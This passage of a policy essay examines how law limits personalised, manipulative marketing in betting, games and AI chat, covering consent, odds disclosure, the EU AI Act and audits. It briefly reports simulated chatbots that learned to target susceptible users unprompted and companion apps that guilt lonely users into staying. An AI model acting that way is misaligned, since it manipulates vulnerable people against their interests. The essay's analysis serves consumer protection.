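Data protection law also requires companies to process data fairly, whether or not they have consent. Lord Justice Warby, who gave the lead judgment, said that processing a person's data might be unfair if the company knew or should have known that something "overbore their will or compromised their ability to choose". He added that if a person tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely, their agreement might not count as unambiguous. These remarks don't bind other courts, but the law firm Lewis Silkin expects future claimants to use them.

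RTM's claim that the processing was unfair is still undecided. The Court of Appeal concluded that the case must return to the High Court, but had yet to settle which issues would go back. On 28 September 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission for part of a further appeal. The court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists three issues, including whether consent is purely objective, but doesn't specify which of them the permission covers. The appeal could therefore change the test for consent again.

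A chat company can get users to click a consent button as easily as a betting site can. If the objective test of consent survives, turning on a clear switch for personalised advertising would probably count as consent, even for a user in crisis. The fairness argument may help chat users more than betting-site customers, because a user who tells an assistant that he can't stop gambling has given the company his own account of his condition. A court would still have to decide whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed.

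Someone who validly consents to a company using their data for marketing hasn't agreed to let it learn which appeals they can't resist. A consent form could state this use explicitly, but people would have to read it, and RTM clicked without reading.

### Publishing the odds

Since 22 March 2024, South Korean law has required game companies to publish the chance of getting each item in a loot box. In *Better than industry self-regulation*, Xiao and Park (2025) checked the country's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games. Of the 90 that sold loot boxes, 84.4% published the odds. Earlier studies that Xiao and Park cite found that a third of games with loot boxes in Britain, where the industry regulates itself, published no odds. In mainland China, where the law also requires disclosure, nearly all such games published the odds, though often where players would struggle to find them.

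The Korean penalties are weak. A company that doesn't publish its odds first gets an order to do so. Only if it disobeys can it face a fine of up to ₩20 million (about $14,500) or its staff a prison sentence of up to two years. The consumer regulator imposed a much larger fine, ₩11.6 billion (about $8.9 million), on the Korean publisher Nexon in January 2024, before the disclosure law took effect. Internal documents revealed during the investigation showed that Nexon had deliberately published wrong odds for the game MapleStory.

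There is little evidence that published odds reduce spending. In a survey of Chinese players, most of those who had seen the odds said they hadn't changed what they bought. About 20% said they spent less and about 10% said they spent more. These are players' own reports, so a trial that showed the odds to a random half of players would be better evidence. Xiao and Park point out that no government tested the measure before adopting it.

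Published odds may not reveal that a company treats players differently. Suppose a game publishes a 1% chance of a rare item, but gives half its players a 1.5% chance and the other half 0.5%. If players pooled their results, they would find an average of 1%, as published. They would notice the difference only if they sorted the results by the trait the company used to set the odds. If that trait were past spending, 10,000 boxes opened by heavy spenders might yield 50 rare items, and 10,000 opened by light spenders might yield 150. One of the Kabam patents describes odds that depend on spending.

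A disclosure rule could deal with this by requiring companies to show each player their own odds and the range other players get. Regulators would still need to check the software, as the Nexon case shows. Even then, players would not learn why a discount appeared just after a losing streak or why the last board was so easy.

European Union law requires online sellers to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. The notice doesn't have to state what other people pay.

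An assistant has no fixed table of odds to publish. A company could label an advertisement as personalised or disclose that an assistant adapts to what it remembers, but the experiments on political advertisements suggest that such warnings don't remove the effect of personalisation. A more useful notice would give the specific reason, such as "you are seeing this because you clicked on two loan advertisements last week". The user could then recognise the tactic and switch it off.

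### Limits on how companies sell

Regulators can also restrict what a company does with a profile. Since October 2020, Britain's Gambling Commission has required betting companies to check customers before giving them VIP treatment. The companies must establish that the customer can afford the spending, look for signs of gambling harm, and have up-to-date evidence of the customer's occupation and source of funds. A named senior executive is accountable for the scheme.

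Under the British rule, heavy spending is a reason to ask questions first, whereas in the VIP programmes at games companies it was itself enough to earn a player more attention. But the rule applies only to licensed gambling businesses. It doesn't cover a mobile game that sells virtual items with no cash value, or a companion app with a premium tier, although the companies that run them could adopt the same practice.

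In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has acted against game companies under general consumer law. In December 2022, Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds over button layouts and other designs that led players to buy things by accident. The settlement bars Epic from charging people without their clear consent and from locking the accounts of customers who dispute a charge.

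In January 2025, the company behind Genshin Impact agreed to pay $20 million, to disclose loot box odds and the exchange rates between its virtual currencies, and not to sell loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent. Xiao and Park count this as the only American enforcement action on loot boxes.

Both settlements dealt with screens and prices that confused players in general, not with profiling. A chatbot that talks someone into a purchase could fall under the same ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The judgment against Papaya, for false advertising, had a similar basis. These laws are useful when a company lies or hides a price, but less so when its statements are all true and it has learned whom to send them to and when.

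European consumer authorities published principles on in-game currencies in March 2025. Under these principles, companies should show prices in real money as well as in coins or gems, should not force players to buy more currency than they need, and should respect the right to cancel. They should also consider consumers' vulnerabilities when they design games. The principles are the authorities' interpretation of existing law, so they create no new offences, and courts may read that law differently.

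The European Commission has been preparing a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act. Its public consultation in 2025 covered manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation, which include most of the practices at issue in games. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Act won't limit what companies can do until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

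### What the EU's AI Act bans

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains two relevant bans. They have applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine for breaking them is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

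The other covers AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The system doesn't have to use a manipulative technique, but it must materially distort the person's behaviour and, again, cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

An inferred trait such as impulsiveness isn't on that list. A 13-year-old's impulsiveness may be due to age, and an adult's may be due to a condition that counts as a disability, but many adults are impulsive for neither reason. A company that targets these adults would break the law only if its technique was itself manipulative or deceptive. The following cases are invented, and each assumes that significant harm is likely.

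| What the AI system does | Ban on exploiting vulnerability | Ban on manipulative techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Learns which 13-year-olds give in to countdown timers and sells them loot boxes | Probably applies, because of age | Applies if the timer is false, and arguably if it is real |
| Steers people in serious debt towards expensive loans | Probably applies, because of economic situation | Applies if the advice is deceptive |
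| Sends free bets to adults with a gambling disorder | Depends on whether the disorder counts as a disability | Uncertain, since an honest offer may not be a manipulative technique |
| Sends honest but well-timed offers to impulsive adults | Probably doesn't apply | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Tells lonely adults that it will suffer if they leave | Uncertain, since loneliness may not be a "social situation" | Probably applies |

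The threshold of significant harm excludes many practices, such as the easier boards in Ascarza and colleagues' trial, which would fall far short of it for a typical player. A system that costs a few people thousands of dollars could meet the threshold, even if its average effect was tiny. According to the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, which matters for products people use every day.

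Both of the Act's bans cover systems that have the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so they don't depend entirely on a company's intentions. They could apply to a chatbot like the ones in Williams and colleagues' simulations, which learned to target susceptible users though nobody had asked them to. But the ban on manipulative techniques includes the word "purposefully", so a company could argue that nobody had chosen the technique.

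The Act may not cover simpler systems at all, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A program with the instruction "after five losses, arrange a win" might not count as AI, however much harm it did. Some well-documented practices, such as selecting VIPs by a spending threshold, use rules this simple.

### Profiles that people can inspect

Researchers have also proposed standards. *Ethical Considerations for Player Modeling* (2017), by Mikkelsen, Holmgård and Togelius, discusses the ethics of building such models at all. Guidelines can help a designer who wants to behave well, but a company that profits from ignoring them can do so unless a regulator or a customer can find out.

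One way to find out is to let people see the model of themselves. RTM's experience shows the value and limits of this. His requests gave him evidence that no ordinary customer would have had, but the lawsuit later produced far more. The data filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets, according to The Guardian, and a person can't do much with those unaided.

A usable disclosure would tell people what the company concluded about them and how it used those conclusions. A betting customer might see that the company rated him "high value", expected him to return after a free bet, and had sent him 40 offers on that basis. He could then correct the rating, delete it or stop the offers. Chen, Wu and colleagues built a dashboard that shows what their probes estimate about a chatbot's user and lets the user change those estimates.

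Showing users their profiles works best when a company stores an explicit score, which a chatbot that learned its behaviour through training may not have. The company can use probes to look for a hidden score, but Holmov and colleagues found some traits hard to tell apart, so the profile shown could easily be misleading. A detailed profile might also help anyone who got into the account, such as a controlling partner or a fraudster.

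### Comparing how a system treats different users

An auditor can check whether a system treats users differently without seeing any of their profiles. The auditor sets up accounts that are alike except for one feature, gives them the same requests and compares the results. In a hypothetical case, a companion app responds to a goodbye with pressure to stay 10% of the time for ordinary users and 15% of the time for users who have described themselves as lonely. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the auditor would need nearly 700 accounts in each group. This is easy with a text-based chatbot but harder with a game that takes weeks to play.

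The auditor also has to guess which feature matters. In one of the simulations, the model treated people differently depending on whether their notes mentioned red or blue, and an audit comparing lonely and contented users would have missed this. The auditor's test accounts also have no real history of giving in. If a system adapts to how each person responds, the auditor would have to program some accounts to respond to guilt and others to flattery, then check after several weeks whether the system had learned the difference.

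A regulator with legal powers could use the company's own logs to check whether customers who later closed their accounts because of gambling problems had received more offers than other customers who spent the same amount. It could also require the company to keep records of every randomised test and of what each model was trained to predict.

### Protecting vulnerable people means detecting them

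A company needs to know which customers are vulnerable to treat them more carefully, but it could use the same knowledge to exploit them. Sky Betting had one system for finding valuable customers and another for finding those at risk, and only the first identified RTM.

Detecting vulnerable players more accurately often requires more intrusive data. Suppose a company suspends marketing to anyone who deposits £5,000 in a month. A man who earns £1,600 a month and gambles all of it will never reach that limit. He would reach a limit of 25% of income in the first fortnight, but the company would need to know what he earns. A record that he probably has a gambling disorder is also sensitive health information, which could harm him if it leaked.

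A model that flags problem gamblers will inevitably flag some customers wrongly, because most customers don't have a gambling problem. If 2.2% of 100,000 customers do, and the model finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others, it flags 1,760 problem gamblers and 9,780 other people, so only about 15% of the flags are right. That would be a poor basis for closing accounts, but it may be good enough for stopping promotional emails, since a customer who stops getting free bets by mistake loses little.

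A law that makes companies liable only for what they know can discourage them from investigating. Warby's phrase "should have known" would reduce that incentive if the courts adopted it.

A more recent case points the other way. Luke Ashton's widow sued the operator of Betfair after he took his own life. The Irish Times' *Flutter’s Betfair unit targeted gambling addict, London court hears in landmark case* (2026) reports the accusation that the company had worsened his addiction. The High Court dismissed the claim in November 2026. Tupikova's *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (2026) reports that the court declined to turn the gambling regulator's code into a duty of care, a legal obligation to avoid carelessly harming someone. A person harmed by a breach of that duty can sue.

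Bethan Lloyd, a lawyer whose firm acted for Sky Betting in the RTM case, told Evans that the ruling matters mainly because it narrows when a company can be held to have known about a customer's disorder (*Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*, 2026). CMS points out that the regulator's code still requires gambling companies to identify and protect vulnerable customers. But if only the regulator can enforce that duty, customers' protection depends largely on how closely it checks that companies comply.

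One partial solution is to let people identify themselves, rather than using a model to find them. British gamblers, for example, can sign up to a list that excludes them from betting. This helps only those who recognise their problem and sign up, and only if companies respect the list. The Guardian reports that the Gambling Commission fined Paddy Power £490,000 in 2023 for sending a promotion to the phones of customers who had excluded themselves.

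Another option is to let companies use a risk score only to reduce the number of offers a person receives. An inspector could check this in the company's logs. If customers with high risk scores got more free bets than similar customers with low scores, the company would have to explain why.

Some protections apply to everyone, so they don't require a company to detect who is vulnerable. A betting company could stop sending offers to any customer for a day after a heavy loss, and a companion app could stop all its characters from claiming to suffer when a user leaves. People who aren't vulnerable would lose almost nothing. Detection is harder to avoid when the same treatment helps some people and harms others. A reminder to come back may be welcome to a language learner and dangerous to a gambler who is trying to stop, so an assistant that serves both has to tell them apart or let them choose.
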